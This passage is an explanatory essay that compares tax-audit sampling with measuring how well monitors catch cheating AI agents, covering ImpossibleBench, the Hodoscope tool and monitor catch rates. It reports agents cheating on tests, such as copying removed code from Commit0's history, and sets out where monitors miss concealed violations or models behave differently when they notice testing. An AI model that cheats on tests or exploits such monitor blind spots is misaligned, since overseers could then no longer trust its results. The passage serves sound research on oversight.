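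An estimate based on tax returns chosen for their high risk will be wrong unless the analyst divides each return's result by that return's chance of selection, as in the correction for police patrols. The researchers designed a method that keeps these chances known. It sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, gives more weight to the riskier bins, and picks returns at random within each bin.

| How the program chose returns | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | No-change rate |
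|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| A tenth at random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| A tenth at random, estimate from those audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Risk bins | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random made the model's estimate much more accurate and reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error. The risk bins removed nearly all of the average error, but individual estimates were still typically off by about a third.

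Exploration did not help the program find more tax. Auditing only the cases with the highest predictions raised the most money, probably because the simulation already included exploration. The first two years of audits were entirely random, and the pool was itself a random sample. Henderson and colleagues warn that an agency choosing from a larger population may need to explore deliberately.

The more serious limit is that the simulation counts only what examiners recorded. Exploration repairs selection and leaves recognition as it was.

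An agency could fix both by re-examining a random sample of the returns that its examiners passed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 layered returns contain violations, and ordinary examiners find 10 of them. The 990 returns they pass then include 90 violations. Specialists who recognise 80% of violations re-examine 99 of those returns, which contain about 9 violations, and find about 7. Since the specialists checked a tenth of the passed returns, the agency would estimate that ordinary examiners missed about 70 violations, which brings the estimated total to roughly 80 instead of 10. This estimate is still too low because the specialists also miss some violations, and it is imprecise because it is based on only 7 finds. But it is far closer to the true total than an estimate from another 1,000 ordinary audits would be.

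The IRS came close to this with the direct audits of S corporations that Guyton and colleagues analysed.

Shallow random audits may also do some harm. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* compared randomly audited British taxpayers with unaudited ones and found that those judged compliant by examiners became less compliant afterwards, while those who were caught became more compliant. An evader who passes a superficial audit may well learn that their method of hiding works.

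### Planting violations

A more direct way to measure recognition is to mix in cases whose answers are already known. If reviewers or a monitor catch *k* of *n* planted violations, the estimated miss rate is 1 − *k*/*n*. Catching 80 of 100 gives an estimate of 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Even if they catch all 100, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%.

ImpossibleBench does something similar for AI agents. It gives an agent programming tasks that it cannot complete honestly, so any run that passes the tests must have cheated. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) used it to compare language models as monitors, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of honest runs. GPT-4.1 caught 36% of the cheating and GPT-5.4-mini caught 86%. These rates could not be calculated from flags in ordinary use, because the number of missed cases is unknown there.

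The miss rate applies only to the kinds of violation that someone planted. In the first example, examiners saw 100 simple violations and 100 concealed ones, and recognised 80 of the simple ones and 10 of the concealed ones. If the agency plants only simple cases, it will measure a recognition rate of 80%, divide its 90 finds by 0.8, and conclude that there were about 113 violations among those examined, when there were 200. To estimate the total correctly, it would have to plant both kinds and correct the count for each separately. That requires knowing how the concealed violations work, and an agency that knew this could probably teach its examiners to recognise more of them.

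Planted cases are most useful for checking that a monitor has not become worse. A developer can run every new version of the monitor on the same set of cases and see whether the catch rate falls. A high catch rate on old cases is much weaker evidence that the monitor will catch a new model that cheats in other ways.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

Planted cases can't reveal a violation that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to help people notice such behaviour without first defining it. Hodoscope splits each agent's transcript into single actions and uses a language model to summarise each action in general terms, such as "search for a function definition". It then turns each summary into a list of numbers and places it on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

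It then compares groups of runs, for example from different models on the same tasks. If *f* is the density of a group's actions at some point on the map, the score for group *g* there is

*Δ* = *f* for group *g* − average *f* for the other groups

A high score means this group does something there that the others rarely do. A person reads a few of these actions and decides whether they are wrong.

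The researchers found a fault this way in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed from a program. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents had copied it. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores each fell by about 12.5 percentage points. Judging by the scores, the test had only 16 tasks, so those four models each solved two fewer, which could partly be luck. MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer and took almost four times as long, which is better evidence that it had been copying.

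Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed cheat. In SWE-bench, the third test here, agents try to fix known software bugs.

| Test | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where one group had impossible tasks and the other had ordinary ones. A developer looking at real use would rarely have two groups that differ so clearly. The figures also measure the effort to find one example of a fault, which may be much less than the effort to find every kind of fault.

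A reader who gets the right transcript can still miss the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 was shown an agent looking up the answer in a project's history, the model called the lookup a routine step. It recognised the cheating only after reading a report that described the loophole. Hodoscope leaves this judgement to people, who can make the same mistake.

Once reviewers know about a kind of cheating, they can show the monitor examples of it. On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues added six examples to the monitors' instructions.

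| Monitor | Caught with general instructions | Caught with six examples added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but made the strongest monitor much worse. The researchers think the examples may have led it to focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own judgement. If so, a developer who keeps giving a capable monitor examples of tricks found last year could be narrowing what it looks for, much as an agency narrows its searches when it follows last year's finds.

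Hodoscope works less well when every group misbehaves equally often, because nothing then stands out. A violation that occurs in a single run may also not form a visible cluster. If a capable model's harmful actions resemble ordinary work, they would appear in the same part of the map as that work, so this kind of search probably also finds crude violations more easily than subtle ones.

### Many copies of one suspect

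An AI developer can do things that no tax agency can. The IRS can't make a taxpayer live the same year 300 times, but a developer can restart a model from the same point and watch what it does. If the model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 300 runs. The developer can also change one detail, such as whether the prompt contains a tempting hint, and see whether the behaviour changes. This can reveal an influence that the model never mentions.

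All copies of a model also share the same weights, the numbers set during training. One confirmed violation is therefore evidence about every copy, and a developer can retrain them all or add a new safeguard to them all. Catching one tax evader, by contrast, reveals little about others unless they used the same adviser. Finally, a developer can examine a model's activations as well as what it writes. The probes described earlier show that evidence from activations is still unreliable, particularly for kinds of lies missing from the training data.

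Replaying a run doesn't make the monitor better at recognising violations, though. If the monitor catches only a tenth of these violations, 300 runs give a 26% chance of catching one, and the developer needs about 3,000 runs to reach 95%. If the monitor can't recognise the violation at all, no number of runs will help. A model may also behave differently in a replay if it notices that the situation is artificial.

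Shared weights create the same problem on the monitor's side. Ten human reviewers who each independently miss half of all violations would all miss a given violation only about once in a thousand cases, but ten copies of one monitor may all miss it for the same reason. Running the monitor again corrects only the mistakes it makes by chance. The IRS can estimate what weak examiners overlook by comparing them with examiners who find far more, but this comparison isn't possible with identical copies.

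Using monitors from different developers should help, provided that they don't all share the same training data or the same weaknesses. It also allows a rough estimate of what both missed. If two monitors review the same transcripts and their errors are independent, then

estimated violations = finds by the first × finds by the second / finds they share

Suppose there are 100 simple violations and 100 concealed ones, and each of two monitors catches 80% of the simple ones and 10% of the concealed ones. Each monitor finds 90 violations, and 65 of these are the same, so the formula gives an estimate of about 125 violations instead of 200. The estimate is too low because both monitors are more likely to catch simple violations than concealed ones, even though their errors are independent within each kind.
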